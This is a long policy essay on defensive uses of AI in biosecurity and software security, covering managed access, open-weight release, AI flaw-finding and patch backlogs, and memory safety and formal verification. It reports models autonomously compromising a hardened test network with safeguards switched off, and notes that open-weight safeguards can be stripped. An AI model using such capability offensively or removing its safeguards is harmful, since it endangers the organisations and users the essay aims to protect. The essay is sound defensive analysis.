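No screening tool can stop a company that refuses to use it or a state that makes its own DNA. Members of an industry consortium screen voluntarily and account for an estimated 80% of global synthesis. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* supports a bipartisan US bill, introduced in 2026, that would make screening compulsory. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* also asks for companies to keep records of orders, so that investigators can trace a threat that screening misses. Such a law would extend screening to companies outside the consortium, and open software would make it cheaper for them to comply.

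Researchers who find a weakness in screening also have to decide what to publish. Wittmann and colleagues faced this decision with a paper that appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Co-author Eric Horvitz explains in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening software failed to recognise. The team, which worked entirely on computers, spent ten months developing fixes confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others, and published only after screening companies had widely adopted the fixes.

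The journal had rejected an earlier version because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025). The team adopted managed access, sorting the data and code into tiers by hazard and handing them to IBBIS. A researcher who wants the sensitive parts must state their identity, employer and purpose, get approval from an expert committee and sign a usage agreement. The arrangement, which is funded by an endowment, also has rules for releasing material when the risk subsides and for passing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

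This arrangement preserves some outside checking without making the method public. The drawback is that a committee decides who counts as a legitimate scientist, and someone without a well-known institution behind them may have more trouble persuading it. Secrecy without an end date tends to outlast the reason for it, so the rules for release and succession are worth copying.

The case also shows that coordinated disclosure can work in biology when someone can fix the weakness, as the maintainers of screening software can. They need to act together because a weakness in one screening tool often exists in the others, as Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi (2026) note in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*. Their consortium is now setting up a standing group to handle such reports.

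### Who gets the strongest AI tools

Managed access can apply to AI models as well as to data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes it for biology. According to the summary in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the framework says access should depend on how risky the tool is.

In cybersecurity the corresponding strategy is "differential access", which dates from June 2025. A developer whose AI model is good at hacking tries to arrange access so that defenders gain more than attackers, choosing among three approaches:

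- Promote access: for lower-risk abilities, the developer releases the tool openly or even subsidises defenders who adopt it.
- Manage access: for medium-risk abilities, the developer checks who the users are, monitors what they do and gives priority to those whose work protects others.
- Deny by default: for the riskiest abilities, only a few carefully vetted defenders get in. A government might keep the model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences for them.

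Even the strictest approach should benefit defenders. Attackers may steal a powerful model, build their own or wait for a downloadable one, so a developer who denies everyone access leaves defenders unprepared for abilities that attackers will eventually have.

Deciding who counts as a defender means judging how safely an organisation could use the model and how much other people depend on that organisation. A major software supplier may do well on both. A rural hospital is vital to its patients but may have nobody who can run the model, so a security company might have to run it for the hospital. Independent researchers may run no important systems but still repair code that millions of people use.

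These criteria tend to favour organisations that are already large and well connected. Small businesses are among the last to get access, and foreign defenders may not get it at all. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, left out Chinese technology firms. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reports an antitrust concern that such selective access might illegally restrain trade. A company that sells access to its models also has a commercial interest in deciding who is trustworthy.

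How much exclusion hurts depends largely on what happens to the findings. A small firm in Kenya that can't use the model still benefits if the model's users repair the web browser it relies on. Glasswing's partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, but Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026 to let them share findings and tools with outsiders, according to Quartz (2026). That removed one of the worst drawbacks of a closed programme. The objection still applies to software that only the excluded organisation uses, such as a water company's custom control system. Nobody inside the programme is likely to examine that system, so the company needs access to the model or someone willing to run it there.

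Restricted access is easier to justify when it is temporary, when repairs reach everyone, and when people the developer turns away can appeal to an outside body.

### Open-weight models for defenders

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without a gatekeeper's approval. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the benefits for defenders, who can inspect the model, adapt it and use it on their own machines to look for flaws or respond to an attack. A hospital doesn't have to send sensitive records to an AI company, and a country doesn't depend on a foreign supplier that might withdraw the service.

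Attackers get the same freedom, and nobody can take it back. After an open release, the developer can no longer watch for abuse, cancel accounts or repair a faulty safeguard for every user at once, as it could with a closed model. Tse and colleagues stress that an attacker doesn't need much skill, because one capable team can strip out the safeguards and post the result for others to download. They recommend judging an open-weight model by the worst that a well-resourced group could make it do, and setting a stricter limit than for a closed model.

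How much a release adds to the danger also depends on what attackers can already get. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Epoch published its estimate on 16 October, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the gap may have narrowed since.

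Defenders who get early access to a closed model can therefore expect a head start of perhaps half a year. That is longer than any of the disclosure deadlines above, but it helps little if most of the flaws they find are still unfixed when it ends.

Moonshot tried to make its model less useful to attackers by removing cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so the released model still kept 48 points of a possible 57.5-point improvement.

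Filtering the training data is one of the better safeguards for an open model. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious retraining far better than models given safeguards after training. However, a user can supply the missing information while the model is running. Filtering is probably also harder to apply in cybersecurity, because much of a model's hacking ability is ordinary programming skill, which developers want to keep. Honest security testers also lose access to whatever the filter removes.

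A developer can also delay the release instead of weakening the model. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners tested one model, GLM-5.3, before wider access began. Its weights became public only after safety evaluations. This gives defenders a head start and still leads to an open release. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, so they have an interest in presenting this approach as responsible, though that doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound.

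Özcan and colleagues would go further and require credible evidence that the risks are manageable before any advanced model becomes open. They also identify the weak point in such a policy, which is that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. A careful developer's restraint then only delays the publication of such a model until a less careful developer catches up.

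Deciding whether to use an open-weight model is much easier than deciding whether to release one. A hospital that runs a model already on the internet gives attackers nothing new. The serious risk comes from releasing a model that is better at attacking than anything attackers can already download.

### A procedure and a worked case

A developer can start from the assumption that everything will be public and then look for reasons to hold particular parts back:

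1. Separate the design, the data, the findings and the model.
2. For each part, compare what attackers would gain with what they can already get. If they would gain little, publish.
3. If publication would expose a weakness, find out who can repair it. Where someone can, set a deadline that fits the time a repair takes. Where nobody can, share precautions and withhold the method.
4. If a release would be dangerous and impossible to undo, begin with a small group of users.
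5. For everything withheld, write down who may have it, who hears appeals and when the decision comes up for review.

Suppose a small nonprofit has built an AI tool that looks for security flaws in hospital infusion pumps, the machines that deliver drugs into a patient's vein. The tool consists of a program that directs an AI model and checks its results. The group retrained an open-weight model to write working attacks, and several hospitals lent the group maps of their networks for testing. The tool has found 40 flaws in pumps from three manufacturers.

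The program can be public from the start, under a copyleft licence. Attackers already have similar programs, and the manufacturers' engineers could run this one before they sell the next pump. The network maps should stay private because they would show an attacker where to go in each hospital. Other researchers can test the program on an invented network instead.

The right way to handle the 40 flaws depends on the manufacturer. Two of the companies are still in business, so the group reports the flaws to them and sets a deadline for repairs. Thirty days would probably be too short, because a hospital may have to take each pump out of use to update it. In the meantime, the group can tell hospitals which models are affected and advise them to disconnect those pumps from the network where that is safe. The third manufacturer has closed and cannot repair its pumps, so the group gives hospitals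 the same advice, urges them to replace the pumps and keeps the details of the attack to itself.

The hardest decision is whether to publish the retrained model. The group should first compare it with the best models that anyone can download. If it is no better at attacking pumps, withholding it protects nobody, and publishing it would let hospitals abroad run their own checks. If it is clearly better, the group should keep the weights private and offer to run the tests for any hospital that asks, in any country. An outside panel should hear complaints from hospitals the group refuses. The group should repeat the comparison every three months, because at the pace of progress in late 2026, a freely available model could match its own within about half a year.

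## Finding and repairing flaws in shared software

Programmers usually build on free components that other people maintain, such as encryption libraries and image converters. The same component can end up in phones, infusion pumps and power stations, so a flaw in it exposes everyone who depends on it, and a single repair can protect them all. This makes repairing shared components potentially one of the most useful applications of open defensive technology. AI has made the flaws easy to find, but a small number of people still have to spend time repairing them, and during 2026 they received reports much faster than they could act on them.

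### One flaw, from discovery to repair

The open-source encryption library wolfSSL runs on billions of devices and has a good reputation for security. Even so, the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a fake bank website could then have looked genuine to its visitors. The library's maintainers have since repaired the flaw. Users are safe from a flaw like this only after it has been discovered, confirmed and repaired, and the repaired version has been released and installed.

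Finding flaws in software used to be slow. The standard automatic method is fuzzing, feeding a program huge amounts of malformed input and watching for crashes. Google has fuzzed open-source projects for free since 2016 through a service called OSS-Fuzz. But fuzzing tends to miss flaws that don't cause a crash, such as accepting a forged certificate. An AI model can read the code, identify where it might fail and write a test to check. Google's AI bug-hunting project, Big Sleep, found a flaw in the database engine SQLite that human reviewers had missed. Murphy and Stone (2025) recount in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the flaw was fixed before the code reached users.

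Next, someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and check whether the maintainers already know about it. Anthropic uses six outside security firms for this. By 2 November 2026 its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and the firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six. The firms judged 94% of those they reviewed to be real, including flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report.

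AI can also draft the repair, sometimes in under an hour. A maintainer still has to check that the change removes the cause of the flaw, doesn't break other people's programs and doesn't add a new flaw. In May 2026, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so the typical wait is probably longer.

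A repair protects users only once it is in a version they use. Maintainers often fix the version they are developing and then have to copy the change to older versions, which they sometimes fail to do. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses a search for these missing repairs and notes that such searches, once very hard, are now very easy. Attackers can run the same search and learn from the public repair what is wrong with the older version.

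Maintainers do not control whether users install their repairs. Some suppliers now release many repairs at once, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number. The suppliers' customers still have to test and install them. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a repair, whether or not anyone has installed it.

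### What the main programmes have achieved

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test how well AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), an analysis, describes it as the largest such contest so far. For the final, in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. The average repair took 45 minutes, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

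DARPA reports these results as 86% of flaws found and 68% repaired, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. These percentages fit a total of 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The presentation lists 70 planted flaws, which lowers the shares to 77% and 61%. With either total, the systems repaired about four out of five of the flaws they found.

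DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task, but the cost per repaired flaw was much higher. A bug report without a repair counted as a success, and the $359,000 computing bill implies roughly 2,400 successes, so different teams must have scored for the same flaws many times. Dividing the bill by the 43 distinct flaws repaired gives about $8,300 each, excluding the engineers' time and the prizes, which DARPA put at more than $29 million over the whole contest. That is still a reasonable price for removing a serious flaw, since companies sometimes pay hundreds of thousands of dollars just to learn about one.

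The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 repairs for such flaws, all in Java programs. None of these repairs was for a program in C, the older language used for much of the internet's basic software, so the contest gives weaker evidence about repairing that software than readers might conclude from the headline figures.

All seven teams agreed to publish their systems as open source. The news site Cybersecurity Dive reports that the systems cost far less to run than Mythos. One of the contest's tools, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects, according to a summary on daily.dev. Buterin's strategy calls for public tools of this kind.

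In the contest, no maintainer had to accept the repairs for the planted flaws, and nobody had to install them. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, needed maintainers to accept its repairs and people to install them. Within weeks, its first partners, about 50 organisations, found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software and in other critical software. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's May update doesn't give the programme's cost, so it doesn't show whether Glasswing was better value than the contest.

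Organisations that control their own code can repair it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that runs on a less capable public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says much of that speed came from these companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

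Glasswing's open-source work has gone much more slowly. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of repairs for 97, according to a message on Openwall (2026), a security mailing list. By 2 November the figures were 5,087 and 629. The share repaired had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws with no known repair had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between those dates, Anthropic reported an average of about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three repairs a day.

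These counts are imperfect. Anthropic removed many duplicate reports from its November total, and VulnCheck found that some flaws were repaired before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding while the details are still secret. Once the details are public, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the finding.

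GitHub, which hosts most open-source code, and its owner Microsoft tried sending maintainers fewer, better reports. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot that turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six projects. An AI model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a repair before anyone contacted the maintainers. The manual checks took about two days per project, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). By 15 November the maintainers had repaired 55 of the flaws, but only 14 of those repairs had reached an official release.

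Microsoft researchers also used the pilot's tool on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports 38 repairs. The security firm Trail of Bits, which came second in the DARPA contest, has reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source codebases and publishes how many have a repair.

| Programme | Reported | Repaired | Share repaired |
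|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing (open-source projects) | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Microsoft on the Linux kernel | 59 | 38 | 64% |

The small programmes did much better. Careful checking and ready-made repairs probably helped, because they left maintainers with less to do. Glasswing sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an outside firm's check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. However, the programmes in the table aren't directly comparable. Many companies pay developers to work on the Linux kernel, and all six projects in the pilot receive money from a GitHub fund, while many of Glasswing's reports went to projects with far fewer people. Trail of Bits' total also includes reports that turned out to be wrong. Even so, donors should probably fund more people to confirm and repair flaws rather than more scanning.

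### What maintainers say

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a tool for moving data across the internet that has many billions of installations. In the October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes two very different waves of AI reports. The first was mostly junk reports of functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened, and rejecting them day after day wore people out. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

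Then the quality of the reports improved, while the volume stayed high. This is better for curl's users but in some ways harder on its maintainers, because a good report takes longer to assess than an obvious fake. Stenberg says each one takes hours to days. AI models are very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether an attacker could use them. Several people run the same tools, so the team receives duplicate reports. Few reports include a fix, although fixing a flaw is usually quick once the team has confirmed it.

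A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the GitHub pilot, says that repair is the hard part and depends entirely on maintainers' limited time. An ImageMagick maintainer in the same pilot said that reading and understanding an ordinary security report takes 30 minutes to an hour before any repair can begin. The bottleneck differs between projects, but confirming flaws and repairing them both take time from the few people who know the code well.

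Other projects are still dealing with the first wave. In *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, Mirko Zorz (2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey in which large projects suffered most from low-quality AI submissions and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they have time to fix them. The request is understandable, but slower reporting doesn't slow down attackers, who may be finding the same flaws with similar tools.

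### A model of the race

A simple model shows why the speed of repair matters so much. Suppose a piece of software in use contains a flaw. Attackers find it at rate *a* and defenders at rate *d*, both per year. Once a defender has found it, a patch lag of *L* years passes before the repair is running on a given machine. The machine escapes only if defenders find the flaw first, which has probability *d*/(*a* + *d*), and attackers then fail to find it during the lag, which has probability exp(−*aL*). The chance that attackers can use the flaw is therefore:

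1 − [*d* / (*a* + *d*)] × exp(−*aL*)

Suppose *a* is 0.1, *d* is 0.4, and the lag is three months. Attackers would need ten years on average to find the flaw, and defenders would need two and a half. Defenders find it first 80% of the time, and attackers miss it during the lag 97.5% of the time, which leaves attackers a 22% chance. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

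| Case | *a* | *d* | Lag | Chance that attackers can use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 months | 22% |
| Only defenders search ten times faster | 0.1 | 4 | 3 months | 5% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 1 | 4 | 3 months | 38% |
| Both search faster, and the lag falls tenfold | 1 | 4 | 9 days | 22% |

When both sides speed up equally, defenders still find the flaw first 80% of the time, but attackers do ten times as much searching during the same three months. Better searching by defenders can't fully make up for this, because a three-month lag would leave attackers a 22% chance even if defenders found every flaw instantly. The second row of the table shows the value of a head start like Glasswing's.

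This is more pessimistic than Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which assumes that a flaw becomes useless to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. That is nearly true when a company repairs its own website the same afternoon, but not when a flaw stays unrepaired for months until a volunteer fixes it.

The race model is still too kind to defenders in one respect, because it assumes that attackers search blindly throughout the lag, even though a published repair can give the flaw away. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, so projects need to repair and release faster. Suppose that half of the three-month lag falls after publication, and that attackers need a month on average to work out an attack from the repair. The 22% in the starting case then rises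 to 82% for a machine that waits the full three months. Time lost after publication therefore does far more damage than time lost before it, and automatic updates are worth a great deal. (They also carry a risk, because an attacker who corrupts an update can reach everyone at once, as someone nearly did in 2024 through the xz compression tool.)

Many attacks need a chain of flaws, which the model also leaves out. If an attacker needs three particular flaws and has an independent 22% chance with each, the whole chain has about a 1% chance of working, and repairing any one of the three breaks it. Defenders can't count on this, because several different flaws might work at each stage. If there are five for each of the three stages, the attacker's chance rises to 36%. The model also doesn't include the new flaws that programmers keep adding.

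### How capable AI attackers are now

AI models are quickly getting better at cyberattacks. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have exceeded that trend.

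In December the institute published the results of its hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Staff spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many recommended security practices, and nobody deliberately added a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

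| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier test networks.

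Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. No defenders were watching the network, whereas a real security team would have hours to notice an intruder and cut off access. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The test therefore doesn't show that these models could break into any well-run company, but it does show that hardening a network is no longer enough to keep out the best models if no one is monitoring it.

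Another evaluation, the security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found clearer limits when it tested that model on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top tier, called Elite. Irregular's figures don't cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Organisations that repair slowly

Murphy and Stone argue that debates about attack and defence usually picture a defender who invests in security, such as Google, but that most companies are very different. Many are what they call "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and install security updates late. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training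 in the previous year.

Neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble, because breaking into a company took skilled people at almost every stage and there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals. A small manufacturer could be easy to attack and still not be worth anyone's time. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this by lowering the cost of each extra attack, so that criminals can profit from targets they used to ignore. They also expect it to help criminals build attacks sooner after a flaw becomes known, so a company that catches up with today's best practice may still be too slow.

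In the race model, a company that takes two years to install a repair has a 35% chance of being exposed to any given flaw, which rises to 89% if both sides search ten times faster. The people who write the repair can do little to reduce this risk, because nearly all of the delay is inside the company. The median cost of $168 in the UK test is low enough to make very small targets worth attacking, and most trailing-edge networks are probably easier to break into than Zero Energy. Criminals would first need a comparable model without safeguards, which may take some months to get.

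Murphy and Stone predicted in August 2025 that attacks would soon increase dramatically. Mosk's study of Glasswing found that the number of exploited flaws in the participating firms' products did not change after the launch. But Mosk studied the products of large technology firms, and the prediction concerns everyone else. Attacks on small companies can also rise without attackers using more flaws, because they can use one old flaw against thousands of companies that never installed the repair.

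These companies are unlikely to reform on their own, because they tend to spend more on security only after an attack, and much of the damage falls on other people, such as customers whose data leaks. Measures that require little from the company are more promising. Suppliers can install updates automatically, or run the software themselves so that customers have nothing to update. Basic precautions such as two-factor authentication and secure default settings also help, because they don't depend on any single repair arriving in time. Zeljka Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that, after the UK test, the country's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. This is sensible advice, but organisations without security staff may have nobody to carry it out.

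### Will defenders run out of flaws to fix?

Optimists reply that the current trouble is temporary because, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a good enough search will eventually find every flaw. Anthropic expects much the same future as Buterin, in which AI catches flaws before developers release their code. In the race model, attackers cannot exploit a flaw that developers remove before release, because it never reaches a user's machine. Developers also have an advantage at this stage because they can search new code before anyone else sees it.

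The evidence so far doesn't show the supply of flaws running out. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. A clean scan may mean that the program is sound, or that the model has reached its limit, in which case the race starts again whenever a stronger model comes out. Stenberg says the flow of reports about curl has not slowed, even though its code is among the most closely examined in the world.

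New flaws arrive as well. If programmers add 100 flaws a year, and each one survives for the average time that defenders take to find it plus the patch lag, the number present settles at:

100 × (1/*d* + *L*)

With the starting values from the race model, this comes to 275 flaws. If defenders search ten times faster, the total falls to 50, but it never reaches zero. Defenders have already found half of those 50, so at that point a shorter lag helps as much as a better search. If AI coding tools doubled the number of new flaws, the total would rise to 100. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, warns in *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) that these tools are adding to the backlog of security work. Repairs can also introduce new flaws.

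The optimists are probably right about browsers, operating systems and other programs with paid teams that can scan every change before release. Their argument is much weaker for a volunteer's library with 40 unanswered reports, and weakest for a hospital's custom software whose author has retired. A good test would be to run each new model on programs that maintainers have already repaired using the previous one. If each model finds fewer serious flaws than the last, despite being better at searching, the supply of such flaws is running down. Developers can already prevent some kinds of flaw by writing the program in a language that makes them impossible.

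## Removing whole classes of software flaws

Some ways of writing software make a whole kind of mistake impossible, so nobody has to find the resulting flaws, report them or install repairs. Repairing a flaw, by contrast, doesn't stop the next programmer from making the same mistake. About 70% of the reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and the Chrome browser come from memory errors in C or C++ programs, according to *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026), a talk by a DARPA programme manager. In the earlier example, programmers added 100 flaws a year and the number present settled at 275. If they added 70% fewer, it would settle at about 83, even if nobody searched or repaired any faster.

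The easiest method is to write new code in a language that prevents memory errors. Isolating a program's components from each other often takes more work, because engineers may have to redesign the program. Proving mathematically that a program does what it should has taken by far the most work, although AI is making it easier.

### Memory-safe languages

Wallach shows a short C program that checks a password. It sets aside eight bytes of memory for what the user types and stores a number nearby that starts at 0 and changes to 1 if the password is right. The program never checks the length of the input, so if an attacker types twenty letters, the extra ones can overwrite the number. The number is then no longer 0, and the program lets the attacker in. Even the correct password is one byte too long for the space, because C stores an extra byte after the last letter to mark the end of the text.

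In a memory-safe language such as Rust, every piece of text is stored with its length. The language either rejects a faulty program before it runs or stops it when it tries to reach past the end of the text. It also prevents a program from using memory it has already released. Rust is about as fast as C. Operating systems need to switch off some of the checks to control hardware, and programmers can do this in blocks of code marked "unsafe".

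The best evidence that this works comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Google concentrated on new code instead of rewriting everything, and by 2025 its Android engineers were adding slightly more Rust than C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time that year. The platform's 5 million lines of Rust had produced one known memory vulnerability, which the team caught before release. This is a rate of 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++.

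The comparison favors Rust because the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if 50 such flaws remain undiscovered for the one found, Rust's rate would still be 100 times lower. The switch also seems to save work. Rust changes were in review for about 25% less time, and engineers undid medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Google compared changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of developers, though it didn't assign the languages at random.

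A memory-safe language does not prevent many other mistakes. It would not necessarily have prevented the wolfSSL flaw, which let attackers forge certificates, because a program can handle memory correctly and still accept a forged certificate. It can also make a program crash where an attacker could otherwise have broken in. In November 2025, a Rust program at the internet company Cloudflare stopped because a required value was missing, which caused an outage.

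Rewriting old code is the expensive part. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1,000 a line, or $1 trillion for a billion lines. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* describes TRACTOR, a programme that aims to automate the translation and match the quality of a skilled Rust programmer's work. Older translators mostly reproduce the C program's unsafe operations in Rust, which removes little of the danger. AI can do much better on small programs, and Google's Gemini translated a password checker perfectly. On larger programs, according to Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, relying on AI alone leads to unpredictable hallucinations and code that doesn't compile. Galois, one of the TRACTOR contractors, therefore has AI rewrite the code in small steps and checks them with conventional program analysis.

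Six teams began work in June 2025, and in early 2026 Wallach thought it too early to say which approach was winning. AI agents have since translated some whole interpreters (programs that run other programs) into safe Rust that passes the supplied tests, with only occasional human help. But passing the tests may not persuade a maintainer to abandon code that has worked for 20 years, especially since old programs often have few tests. It is also unclear what counts as a faithful translation. The C password checker can crash if the visitor supplies no password, while Gemini's version quietly exits. Exiting is better, but in a large system another program might depend on the crash.

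A limited budget is probably best spent first on parsers, the parts of a program that read files and messages from outside. Attackers control their input, and Wallach says hand-written C and C++ parsers are arguably the source of 80% of catalogued vulnerabilities. Google has replaced Chrome's parsers for PNG images and web fonts with Rust versions.

### Isolating components

Developers can also run a risky component in a sandbox, which gives it only the permissions it needs for its task. If a browser opens images in a sandbox that can't read the user's files, an attacker who takes over the image reader needs a second flaw to reach those files. Sandboxes can protect old C programs that are impractical to rewrite. Chrome has used sandboxes for years and still has security problems, partly because attackers find ways out of them.

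The operating system's kernel usually enforces these boundaries, so a flaw in it can undo the isolation of every component at once. A small kernel is therefore one of the best candidates for formal verification, which can rule out far more kinds of flaw than a safe language can.

### How a proof about a program works

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets a written specification. Here is a tiny example in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs:

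```
def withdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  if amount ≤ balance then balance - amount else balance

theorem never_rises (b a : Nat) : withdraw b a ≤ b := by
  unfold withdraw
  split <;> omega
```

The first two lines are the program. It subtracts a withdrawal from a bank balance if there is enough money, and otherwise leaves the balance alone. The line that begins with "theorem" contains the specification that, for every balance *b* and every amount *a*, the new balance is no higher than the old one. The last two lines are the proof. They split the program into its two cases and settle each with arithmetic. Lean's checker accepts the proof only if every step follows. Unlike a set of tests, the proof covers every possible withdrawal.

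The checker rejects a bad proof no matter who wrote it, but a valid proof guarantees only what the specification states. A program that wiped out every customer's balance would also meet this specification, so the bank needs a second theorem stating that after a successful withdrawal, the new balance plus the amount equals the old balance. The proof also covers only amounts of type "Nat", which are whole numbers that can't be negative. If the bank's real software accepts an amount of −100, a customer can "withdraw" it and end up richer, even though the proof is valid.

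The best-known verified system is seL4, a small kernel. In 2009, its developers completed the main proof, which showed that about 8,700 lines of C did what the specification required. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines. The work took around 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into the proof itself and much of the rest into methods and tools that other projects could reuse. At the full 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. The original proof also assumed, among other things, that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of low-level code were correct.

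DARPA tested seL4 on an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). At the start, professional hackers could take over the aircraft easily. Engineers then rebuilt parts of its software and used seL4 to separate the components. In 2015 DARPA gave the hackers six weeks to attack it again, starting with control of the part of the computer that ran the camera. They could disrupt that part but never broke out of it to reach the flight controls.

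The HACMS engineers verified only the kernel and some other critical parts of the helicopter's software and used isolation to contain the rest, which made the project affordable. The trial is good evidence that the isolation held against skilled attackers for six weeks. It took place long before AI could search for flaws, so it would be well worth repeating with the models that broke into the UK's Zero Energy network.

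### How far AI has cut the cost

AI is well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker catches its mistakes. In late 2025 the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reported a large test in which AI models had to write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny's tools find much of the proof automatically. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Models have improved a lot since, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

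In the evm-asm project, Yoichi Hirai is building a verified version of the engine that runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain, written directly in low-level machine instructions for speed. Adding two numbers takes 30 instructions, because the numbers are four times longer than the processor can add in one step. A readable version takes one line. Hirai aims to prove that the fast version always gives the same result as the readable one, so that people only have to read the latter. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, Hirai describes using a phone to approve 200 to 600 changes a day made by AI agents.

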